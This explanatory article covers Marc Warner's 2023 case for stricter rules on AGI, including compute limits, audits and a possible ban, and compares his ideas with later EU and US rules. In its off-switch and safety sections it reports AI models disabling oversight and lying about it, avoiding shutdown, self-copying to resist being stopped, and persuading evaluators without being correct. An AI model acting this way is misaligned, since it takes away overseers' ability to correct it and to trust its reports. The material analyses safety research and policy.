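# Marc Warner's 2023 warnings about artificial general intelligence and his case for strict controls

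## What did Marc Warner say about AGI in 2023, and in what role?

In 2023 Marc Warner, a physicist turned technology executive, ran Faculty, a British company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for businesses and public bodies. He also sat on the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the UK government. That year he argued publicly that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at essentially every task, needed much stricter rules than the AI already in everyday use. In his most widely repeated remark, made in a BBC interview at the start of June, he said that a ban on systems above a certain size might come at some point. He spoke about AGI again at a panel for university alumni in June and in a public lecture at Gresham College in London in November.

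### The physicist, the company and the committee

Warner took a doctorate in quantum computing and then held a Marie Curie fellowship in physics at Harvard, where he specialised in quantum sensing (Gresham College, *Dr Marc Warner*). According to the episode notes for Metacast's *Marc Warner on AI, State Capacity, and Britain's Technological Future* (2025), he moved to AI because he believed it would be the most important science of the century. He co-founded Faculty in 2014 (UKTN, *Faculty founder named Accenture CTO after acquisition*).

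During the Covid-19 pandemic, Faculty built a tool for the National Health Service (NHS) that predicted hospital demand up to three weeks ahead for every NHS trust in England. According to Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic*, the tool used counts of positive cases, calls to the NHS's 111 phone line, and data from Apple and Google on how much people were moving about. Computer Weekly's *NHS England deploys pilot AI tool to forecast A&E admissions* reports that Faculty delivered the tool in July 2020.

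On 13 March, Faculty (2023) announced that OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT and one of the firms trying to build AGI, had asked it to help customers evaluate, adapt and install OpenAI's products. Warner said in the announcement that "whilst the benefits to productivity and wellbeing are vast, the risks are real." This mild statement is his earliest first-hand comment on AI risk that year. He was referring to the risks of a badly deployed product, such as bias or harmful use. The announcement does not mention AGI or limits on its development.

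The BBC could call Warner a government adviser because he sat on the AI Council. The UK government announced the Council's members on 16 May 2019, and its *Leading experts appointed to AI Council* lists Warner as chief executive of Faculty, alongside academics and executives from companies such as Mastercard and DeepMind. The Council had no statutory powers. Under the government's *AI Council Terms of Reference*, members sat "in a personal and voluntary capacity", for roughly two days' work a quarter, and did not represent their employers. When a member spoke to the media and the outlet identified them as a member, as happened in June 2023, the terms required it to be clear that the view was not necessarily the Council's and that the Council did not represent government policy.

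Warning the public about AI was hardly the Council's job. One of the three areas of focus on the UK government's *AI Council* page was to tackle "negative perceptions" of the technology and so raise confidence in it. Warner was still a member when he spoke to the BBC, since the minutes of the AI Council (2023) record him at its last meeting, on 21 June. Members discussed AI safety research that day, and some said the UK should try to influence AI technologies before their release. The minutes do not attribute remarks to individual members, so they do not establish whether Warner repeated there what he had told the BBC.

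### Narrow AI, AGI and compute

Warner sorts AI systems by the range of tasks they can handle. Narrow AI does a limited job, such as translating text or looking for cancers in medical images. Faculty's hospital forecasts are also narrow AI. A narrow system may be extremely good at what it does. In his Gresham lecture, *Human Led Artificial Intelligence*, Warner (2023) gave the example of a chess computer, which can beat him at chess but cannot tell a cat from a dog or order a beer.

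Warner told the BBC that AGI meant algorithms "aimed at being as smart or smarter than a human" across essentially every task. This definition depends on the developers' aim, so a project could meet it before anyone had succeeded. It is more demanding than the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers systems that surpass people at most economically valuable work. In the lecture, Warner also defined superintelligence as a system at least as general as a human and much more capable.

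Warner often spoke as if there were two kinds of AI, but his chart showed a continuous range, with the systems that prompted the debate somewhere in the middle. In the lecture he described ChatGPT as "somewhat less general than me", which made it far more general than a chess computer but still short of AGI.

Compute is the processing power used to train or run a system. Training is a long series of small corrections. In Warner's example, the program has to fill in the last word of "a dog has four ___" and guesses "eyes". It then compares its guess with the word in the real sentence, "legs", and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make that word more likely. The program repeats this for millions of sentences. Every guess and adjustment consists of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one basic step, such as adding two numbers.

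The compute of a training run is the total number of these steps:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

A thousand chips that each averaged 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. FLOP here is the total number of operations, whereas FLOP per second is a speed. Warner told the Gresham audience that the compute used for leading systems had grown about a millionfold in ten years. The total measures how much computation went into a system rather than what the system can do, but Warner used it as a first rough basis for comparison because there is no complete scientific theory of intelligence to provide a better one.

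### The spring of 2023

Two months before the BBC interview, the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (29 March 2023) proposed five principles for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. The principles would not have the force of law, at least at first. Existing regulators, rather than a new one for AI, would apply them in their own fields. A tool for sifting job applications, for instance, would concern the equality and data protection regulators.

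This scheme regulates AI according to how people use it, which is difficult for a system that has no particular use. The government conceded that large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, but it judged specific rules for them "premature". The paper also gives existential risk from AGI as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk for a central government team to monitor.

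The white paper also suggested tracking the compute that developers use to train large language models, possibly with a legal duty to report models over a certain size, on the grounds that compute is much easier to assess and govern than data or talent. Ministers consulted on the idea. The UK government was therefore already discussing compute when Warner raised it, but only as something to measure, whereas he wanted governments to limit it.

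On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. The statement, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calls reducing that risk "a global priority", on a par with dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The BBC reported that Warner also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists another member of the AI Council, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The statement proposes no policy, so Warner's signature does not show whether he favoured a ban, more research, a new international agency or something else.

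### The BBC interview

The interview appeared on 1 or 2 June 2023. The BBC's *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns* mentions a Downing Street meeting "on Thursday", which was 1 June, and the security news site CyberTalk repeated the story on 2 June. The interview was for the general public and was Warner's most forceful statement that year.

Warner told the BBC that narrow AI could come under the same sort of regulation as existing technology. He said AGI needed strong requirements for transparency and audit (examination by someone other than the developer), along with more built-in safety technology, because nobody could give a good scientific justification for thinking it would be safe. He also said the next six months to a year would require "sensible decisions". He was asking for considerably more than the voluntary code of conduct that the American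 secretary of state and a European Union commissioner had called for the day before that Downing Street meeting.

Warner said that "at the very least" there already needed to be "strong limits on the amount of compute" that developers could "arbitrarily" use on such systems. He then raised a ban as a later possibility. There was a "strong argument", he said, that people "may decide" one day that AI had gone far enough, and "ban algorithms above a certain complexity or a certain amount of compute". He added that this decision "needs to be taken by governments and not by technology companies".

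Warner hedged his remark about a ban. He called the argument strong but did not say it had convinced him. He said only that governments "may" make the decision, at some unspecified point in the future. He named no threshold and did not explain how to measure "complexity", which, unlike compute, has no agreed unit. He did not call for an immediate ban or for a ban on AI in general.

The BBC's headline is a defensible but loose account of these words. "Ban possible" is a fair summary of "may decide", but "powerful artificial intelligence" is vaguer than what Warner described, since he meant only systems above some line. The article's opening sentence goes a little further than he did by saying that some AGI systems may eventually "have to be" banned. Warner spoke of a choice that governments might make and did not say they would be forced to make it. "Government adviser" is also accurate, although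 a reader could easily mistake the warning for official advice. The article describes the Council as independent but does not state that the view was Warner's own, a clarification the Council's terms asked for. It is impossible to tell from the article whether he offered one and the BBC left it out.

Warner's remark is still significant despite its hedges. A firm limit on compute forbids any training run above the limit, which is much the same as banning algorithms above a certain amount of compute. The difference may lie in the word "arbitrarily", because a limit on arbitrary use would let a developer go further with permission, while a ban would not. On that reading, Warner already wanted governments to control the size of the largest systems, and left for later whether to ban systems above a certain size completely.

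The BBC article reported that Faculty was among the companies that had discussed AI with the technology secretary, Chloe Smith, at the Downing Street meeting. The attendance list in the UK government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators* names Simon Proffitt as Faculty's representative and does not include Warner. His interview is therefore not a record of what Faculty told ministers that week.

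### The alumni panel and the Gresham lecture

The panel took place in June before London alumni of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Warner spoke alongside Fiona Murray, an associate dean of MIT's business school, and John Gibson, a colleague from Faculty. The record is an article that Faculty (2023) published on 31 July, so Warner's own company chose the quotations. Some of the company's customers were buying help with this technology.

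Here he spent more time on the benefits. He said narrow AI was best thought of as "better software" and that its development "should go as fast as possible", with attention to its comparatively low risks. He also warned European countries against imposing heavy-handed regulation on their own. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT that spring over privacy concerns, and Warner thought governments that tried to "regulate AI out of existence" would only set their own countries back. He preferred that Europe become known for building the technology that makes AI safe.

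Warner could consistently object to one country blocking an existing product over privacy and still consider having governments cap the largest future systems because nobody can show them to be safe. The BBC headline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that he had changed his mind within weeks. He was as wary of AGI as before. He said it was "a very bad idea" to reason by analogy and conclude that AGI would turn out all right because television and the internet had.

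The Gresham lecture, on 27 November, was the longest and most cautious of the three statements. Speaking to a general audience, Warner said he wanted to lay out the debate so that everyone could take part. He divided AI into a green zone, which people understand and control, and a red zone, where they do neither. He said work in the green zone should go ahead as fast as reasonably possible. He asked whether anyone should "venture into this area at all" when discussing the red zone, but did not give a yes or no answer. He thought current development was on the cusp between the two zones.

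He was also more worried about regulation than he had been in June. Governments often struggled to regulate even housing and energy, which they understood well, he said, and poor rules for AI could make matters worse. He attributed the most severe measures he mentioned, including a halt to most research, to a camp he called the pessimists, and he declined to join either them or the optimists. He said anyone who felt certain about the right way to be careful had "more clarity than I do". He explained what compute is and how fast it was growing, but he did not repeat his call for limits on it.

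## Why did he think general AI needs different rules from narrow AI?

Warner gave the BBC a short argument for treating AGI differently. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Humans hold their dominant position on Earth mainly because of their intelligence.
2. AGI would be as intelligent as humans, or more so, across essentially every task.
3. Nobody can give a good scientific justification for thinking that such a system would be safe.
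4. So there is a risk, though harm is not certain.
5. So people should approach AGI with caution, under different rules from those for narrow AI.

Warner's claims about human dominance, AGI and the missing justification are factual, since evidence could count for or against each. His call for caution is a value judgement, because two people who agreed on every fact might still accept different amounts of risk for the sake of new medicines. The step from "nobody can show that it is safe" to "there is risk" also depends on who has the burden of proof. Warner puts it on whoever wants to build the system. Someone who put it on the critics would reply that there is nothing to regulate until the critics identify a specific danger.

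Warner's placement of the burden of proof would be unworkable as a general rule, because hardly any invention comes with scientific proof that it is safe. His exception for general AI depends on the claim that humans are in charge because of their intelligence. If that is right, a machine that matches human intelligence would take away people's advantage, and they might not be able to correct a mistake afterwards. A chess computer poses no such threat, however well it plays. Faculty's account of the alumni panel describes narrow tools as limited in scope and therefore in the harm they can do.

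It is fairly well established that humans came to dominate other animals, but extending this to machines is an analogy that puts people in the animals' position. Warner had told the alumni not to reason about AGI by analogy. Humans evolved under competition for food and territory, whereas engineers choose, within limits, what they train an AI system to do. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues from evolution that general intelligence may harm the beings that have it. This only slightly weakens Warner's argument, because a species can dominate a planet while ruining its own prospects, and the paper treats its conclusion as a further reason for caution about AGI.

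### The map of capability and generality

In the Gresham lecture, Warner replaced the usual single scale of intelligence with a map that has two axes. One is capability and the other is generality, the range of environments in which a system can pursue its goals. A chess computer is capable but narrow, a person is very general and fairly capable, and ChatGPT is between them in generality. Superintelligence is in the corner where both are high. Warner expected his audience to put Einstein in that corner, but he placed him somewhere much more ordinary. He said scientists had repeatedly gone wrong by treating humans as special, as when they put the Earth at the centre of the universe.

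The green and red zones are regions of this map. Green covers the kinds of AI that people have used for decades. Warner compared talk of "regulating AI" to talk of "regulating physics", which ranges from radios to nuclear weapons. The zones are a better reason for different rules than the one he gave the BBC, because they depend on whether anyone understands and controls a system, which generality indicates only roughly.

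Warner said that nobody knew whether a superintelligence could be built, but that no scientific theory made the human brain the limit of information processing. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that even AGI is impossible. It rejects the argument that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does because brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) had replied to an earlier case for impossibility, arguing that Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith had shown only that AGI was impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. Warner doesn't need to prove that AGI is coming, since caution makes sense if it might be possible.

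Warner compared the compute used to train AI systems with the processing a human brain does in its first 18 years to suggest how near general AI was. He judged the most modern systems to be roughly level with the brain, but warned that the estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a figure chosen only for illustration, it does about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP in 18 years (about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds). That is about two thirds of the total for the thousand-chip training run worked out earlier. If the true rate were 10¹³ or 10¹⁷, the brain's total would be a hundred times smaller or larger.

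Such an error changes the timing less than one might expect, because at the pace Warner cited, a millionfold in ten years, training compute grows a hundredfold in three years and four months. A more serious weakness in the comparison is that compute is only an input, so equal amounts need not produce equal ability. Warner pointed out that an 18-year-old without access to human culture would be far less capable. The right comparison might therefore be with all human brains together. The systems of 2023 were well short of that, though he thought they were starting to approach the lower end of the estimate.

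### The coffee robot and the off switch

Warner told a story about a robot to explain why a very capable system would do anything harmful. He tells the robot to fetch him coffee as quickly as possible, and it smashes through the door. He tells it to spare the door, and it steps on the cat. He tells it to spare the cat too, and it snatches a cup from another customer. He forbids stealing, and it tries to brew coffee in a burning kitchen and comes back charred and melted. Finally he tells it that coffee isn't that important if something physical stands in the way, and it returns empty-handed because it is raining.

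The rain example is the most instructive failure because the new rule makes the robot useless, whereas each earlier rule only left another gap. A list of prohibitions cannot specify how much a door, a cat or a wet afternoon matters compared with a cup of coffee. People use common sense to make those trade-offs, and Warner said that specifying them fully was an unsolved scientific problem.

Researchers have seen the same kind of error in real systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right but no better at being right. The developers wanted correct answers but in effect rewarded persuasive ones. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in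 the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Warner's story leaves out this second kind of failure, in which the instruction is good but the system learns the wrong lesson from its training.

The robot example looks dated in one respect, because a language model trained on human writing can produce the answer that nobody wants a trampled cat. But a system can contain that knowledge without acting on it, so commonsense answers aren't enough to predict how it will behave.

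Warner pictured superintelligence as a "universal chess computer". A chess computer has something to maximise, a board and a set of moves. In the universal version, the board is the whole world and the moves are whatever the system can control. He chose the image to keep gods and devils out of the discussion. People don't worry that a chess program will turn evil, but it may well have bugs, as even word processors do.

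The image also explains why switching the system off might be hard. Suppose people give it the goal of reducing the carbon in the atmosphere. Some people earn their living from emissions and have a reason to stop it. The system can't remove carbon while it is off, so it would favour plans that make it harder to stop. It might copy itself onto every computer on the internet, for example. More generally, even without a fear of death or a competitive spirit, a system that maximises its chance of reaching a goal will choose to stay running if that makes success more likely, unless its goal also gives weight to people's wish to stop it.

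Warner left open the possibility of a working off switch. He described one proposal to keep the system permanently uncertain about what people want, so that it asks before doing something they may not want. He argued that engineers have to design such a feature deliberately, because it won't appear by default.

There is now some laboratory evidence for this. Bengio and colleagues report that when researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, also reports laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But an instruction to succeed at all costs gives a model the same single-mindedness that Warner assumes in his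 carbon machine. Experiments that use this instruction show what follows from such a goal, but they don't show much about how often ordinary training produces one.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further in September, after AI agents being tested had breached another company's systems. It wrote in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

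### Where narrow AI ends

Warner counts translation as narrow AI, but a general model that translates can also write software and answer questions about an illness. Rules based on the task would treat the whole model as better software, while rules based on the model would put a translation tool built on it under controls meant for AGI. Warner's own company did work that fits both categories, since it adapted OpenAI's general models to its customers' specific tasks.

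Experts also disagree about where narrow AI ends and general AI begins. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt it to several tasks. On Warner's map it would be much closer to the chess computer than to a person.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still considers the distinction important. Task-specific AI brings measurable benefits where the task is well defined, the data exist and an institution deploys the system deliberately. General-purpose systems are more flexible and raise different governance problems. In healthcare, for instance, they save time on paperwork, where mistakes are usually tolerable. But about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, so people are also asking the same systems questions that may be diagnostic.

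A sensible solution is to apply rules at two points. A hospital regulator would judge the translation tool by its use in the hospital, and separate rules would cover the general model inside it. This keeps Warner's distinction, but his advice that narrow AI should go as fast as possible would no longer hold for a narrow product built on a general model that nobody fully understands.

### Is AGI a coherent idea?

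Neil Lawrence, the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, rejects the concept of AGI altogether. In an interview with John Koetsier, he called it "kind of nonsense" and asked what an artificial general vehicle would be. A bicycle is good for getting to work and keeping fit, and a spy plane is good for outrunning missiles. No vehicle is best for every purpose, because the qualities conflict. Carrying capacity, for example, adds weight, which reduces speed. Lawrence says intelligence involves similar conflicts. A planner and an improviser approach the same task differently, and which does better depends on how uncertain the task turns out to be. He traces the idea that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale to the eugenicists.

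Warner agrees with part of this, since he drew his map because he thought a single scale made no sense. But if Lawrence is right about the trade-offs, two axes are still too few, and the corner of the map reserved for superintelligence may be empty. Lawrence also suspects that most believers in AGI haven't deployed much AI, but Warner headed a company whose main work was deploying it.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) takes the objection further, arguing that humans aren't general either. It argues that Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because people are bad at it, and that ordinary computers beat him easily. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory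 and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have too little of these to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, since people differ so much in ability, education and access to tools.

These are good objections to AGI as a technical term, but they weaken Warner's worry much less. His worry requires only a system that equals or beats people at the abilities they use to stay in control, such as planning, persuasion and programming. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Such a system would satisfy the second step of Warner's argument whether or not anyone called it general. The trade-offs between vehicles also don't carry over neatly to computers, because a computer can run one program for planning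 and another for improvising, while a van can't turn into a jet mid-journey.

Generality can also be measured without assuming a single scale. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simply averaging a system's scores across domains, because strength in one can hide weakness in another. It proposes stricter averages that penalise imbalance. Scores of 90 and 10 have the same ordinary average as two scores of 50, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is only 30. Lawrence's objection still matters to anyone drafting a law. "Essentially every task" is a poor legal test because nobody could say when a system had passed it.

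### Can anyone justify its safety?

Warner's boldest factual claim is that nobody can give a good scientific justification for AGI's safety. Recent reviews mostly support him. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical thresholds for reliability. Computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Tests before release don't provide that assurance either. In one study, tuning language models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

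Models have also become better at telling a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats such behaviour as a major practical obstacle to safety testing. It adds that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, which makes the oversight harder for people to check.

These findings concern existing systems, whereas Warner was talking about AGI. Yoshua Bengio addressed future systems when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its first report in July, saying that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. However, the reviews are not independent of one another, because Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the steering committee in Singapore.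 He had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, as had Warner.

The reviews also support a slightly weaker claim than Warner's, that an expert can have good reasons to expect a system to be safe without being able to guarantee it. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts think AI will never acquire the abilities needed to escape human control, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. These are scientific arguments, though many other experts find them unconvincing. Bengio and colleagues also judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Warner had made much the same point to the BBC.

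### Pessimists and optimists

Even if we accept that nobody can show AGI to be safe or dangerous, it isn't clear what anyone should do. The best part of the Gresham lecture deals with this problem. Warner divided the debate by two questions. The first is how soon superintelligence will arrive, with estimates running from two to five years up to a few decades. The second is how hard alignment will be, meaning getting a superintelligence to care about people.

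| | Superintelligence soon | Superintelligence late |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment hard** | Pessimists: strong regulation, a halt to most research, a single international research centre | No camp named |
| **Alignment easy** | No camp named | Optimists: more research, wide deployment, deal with superintelligence later |

Warner saw drawbacks in every policy the pessimists recommend. Stopping the spread of the technology leaves it with a select few, and stopping research gives up useful applications. Countries that join an international centre may also run secret programmes for economic or military advantage. The optimists' policies are attractive if the optimists are right, but if they are wrong, more research makes what Warner called superweapons more likely, and wide deployment gives everyone access to them.

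The other two combinations of alignment difficulty and timing call for different policies. If alignment is hard but superintelligence is decades away, it would make sense to spend heavily on alignment research without halting everything else. If superintelligence is close and easy to align, the pressing question is who gets to control it.

A rough calculation shows what the BBC argument leaves out. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that a policy removes and c the cost of the policy. The policy is worth having if

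r × p × L > c

Warner's argument establishes only that the probability of catastrophe is above zero. In the lecture he quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, a policy that halves the risk is worth adopting if the catastrophe would do more than 20 times as much harm as the policy. If the catastrophe were human extinction, almost any such policy would seem to meet that test.

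But r can be negative. A treaty that drives research into secret laboratories might increase the danger, the kind of result Warner feared from poor regulation. Delay can also be catastrophic if powerful AI would have helped prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, as its advocates hope. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof leave people exposed.

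Warner suggested working out plausible policies for each corner of the grid, then choosing the combination that best protects against the downsides while keeping the most opportunity. He himself favored speed in the green zone and caution in the red, but left open whether caution meant building openly in small steps or using regulation to slow the race. The case for the compute limits he had asked for in June therefore also has to show that they would remove more risk than they create.

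## What controls did he propose, and how would they work?

Warner listed five controls for the BBC: transparency, audit, built-in safety technology, strong limits on compute and perhaps, later, a ban. He left out nearly all the detail needed to draft a rule, including who would do the auditing. His Gresham lecture fills some of the gaps, because in it he reviewed other industries' safety rules and asked what AI could borrow from them. The details of how limits on compute would work have to come from other people.

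### Transparency

Warner did not say who should disclose what, or to whom. This matters because some facts that a regulator needs would also help a competitor or a thief. The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring different disclosures for different readers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including the compute and energy they used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Companies that build products on these models get a separate set of information, and the public gets a summary of the training data.

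California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

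Transparency also covers accidents, for which Warner's model was the air-crash investigation. He admired the "learning culture" in which investigators try to find the most truthful account of a crash, and he named no drawback. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White. To investigate a reported incident, somebody independent would also need the system's logs, access to the model and the right to publish the findings.

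Warner could have mentioned a drawback. The aviation industry can learn from crashes because it survives each one, but he treated AGI differently because people might not be able to correct a mistake afterwards.

### Audit

Warner's example of making builders prove safety first was nuclear licensing, which requires them to show in advance, in words and in numbers, that a power station's design is safe. As a drawback, he cited critics' claim that the rules have kept safer nuclear power from spreading, so that more people die from coal pollution than from nuclear accidents. If the nuclear standard were applied literally to AGI, no developer could pass, because computer scientists cannot yet produce the numbers. The audit would amount to a ban until the science improved.

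Drug trials are less demanding, since a company only has to test its product in stages before selling it. Warner noted that critics say the bureaucracy keeps medicines from people who then die. Testing before sale may also come too late for AI, because a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous before its release, while a drug in a laboratory fridge is harmless. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would have to step in before training. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and a country that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

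Warner took the idea of red teaming from cybersecurity, where an organisation pays outsiders to try to break into its systems. AI companies had already started doing this with their models in 2023. He named no drawback to it either, but one is that a failed attack shows only that those particular attackers failed.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, developers of the most capable models must carry out and document adversarial testing, which leaves much of the auditing to the companies being audited. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself and to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the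 AI Office's first requests for information*.

American law has moved more slowly towards what Warner asked for. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the bill's sponsors removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

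The White House has a faster, voluntary arrangement. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under an accord signed in September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

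Warner's banking example, the "know your customer" check, would control who may use a model. He thought developers should at first restrict powerful systems to people they knew and trusted. He added that in banking such checks seem to have created enormous burdens without a corresponding fall in fraud. In AI, they work only while the developer runs the model on its own machines, because it can't check who uses a model that anyone can download.

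### Built-in safety and "human-led AI"

Warner told the BBC that his long-term bet was that AI would be worth little without safety, just as an aeroplane is worth little without working engines. On this view, safety is part of the product, and regulators can do their most useful work before the design is finished.

His example in the lecture was Faculty's own approach, which he called human-led AI. It has three principles:

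- **Safe:** every algorithm has a governance mechanism that controls what it does.
- **Modular:** engineers can test and understand each component separately.
- **Human-centric:** the system's structure allows it to explain its results.

Warner said NHS hospitals were already using the approach to manage patient flow. He didn't describe the design, but a simple example illustrates the principles. Suppose one component forecasts tomorrow's admissions and another recommends how many beds to free. Engineers could test the forecasts against past admissions separately from the recommendations. A governance mechanism could block any plan that needed more nurses than were on shift. The bed manager could see which figures led to the recommendation and could overrule it.

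This is sound engineering for a hospital but much harder to apply to a system like ChatGPT. Such a model has billions of internal numbers that developers adjust together, with no separate parts for forecasting and planning. Safe components can also work badly together. The forecast might be accurate on average but poor on bank holidays, when the planning component most depends on it. Warner's examples, including supply chains and keeping machines running, were all in the green zone, so they don't show that the principles would hold for AGI.

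He suggested that developers could get further either by building more general systems from safe, understandable parts and increasing their power gradually, or by aiming directly at very powerful AI but with mathematical guarantees. He also mentioned research programmes outside Faculty, including Stuart Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. Most of this was still research in 2023, so a regulator could not simply have ordered companies to install any of it. The EU's rules require developers to reduce serious risks but let them show in their own way that they have done so.

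### Working out a compute threshold

Compute is the most concrete item on Warner's list because anyone with the right records can calculate it. For a language model there is a standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its guess and about four more to work out the correction. Take a model with 100 billion parameters:

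- With 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- With 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the first model falls just below it and the second exceeds it. Training would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and a developer who wanted to avoid the extra duties could stop there.

The approximation matches one of the Commission's examples. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, for which the Commission gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Regulators can also estimate compute from hardware use. Another of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. If a developer's two estimates differ widely, an inspector can start by asking why.

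Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to be among the most capable and to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption. Unless that challenge succeeds, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable.

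Deciding which compute to count is harder than doing the multiplication. A developer can train a small model on the output of a very large one, called its teacher. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. If only the small model's training counts, developers can easily avoid the threshold. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would therefore add the teacher's compute to the small model's total.

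### How a fixed line ages

Better methods and better data reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Suppose the requirement halves every eight months. After t months it is

compute needed = starting compute × (½)^(t/8)

The compute required would halve three times in two years, so an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would then take 1.25 × 10²⁵. A little over two months later, the requirement would fall below the EU's threshold.

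The eight-month figure is an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes it beside two others that imply halving times of 6 and 7.5 months. A newer estimate by Epoch AI's Anson Ho is much faster. His best guess is that the requirement falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. At his central rate, the 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁴ after two years. At the slow end it becomes 2.5 × 10²⁵, and at the fast end 4 × 10²², which is below the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and it is too weak to justify writing a timetable of future thresholds into a statute.

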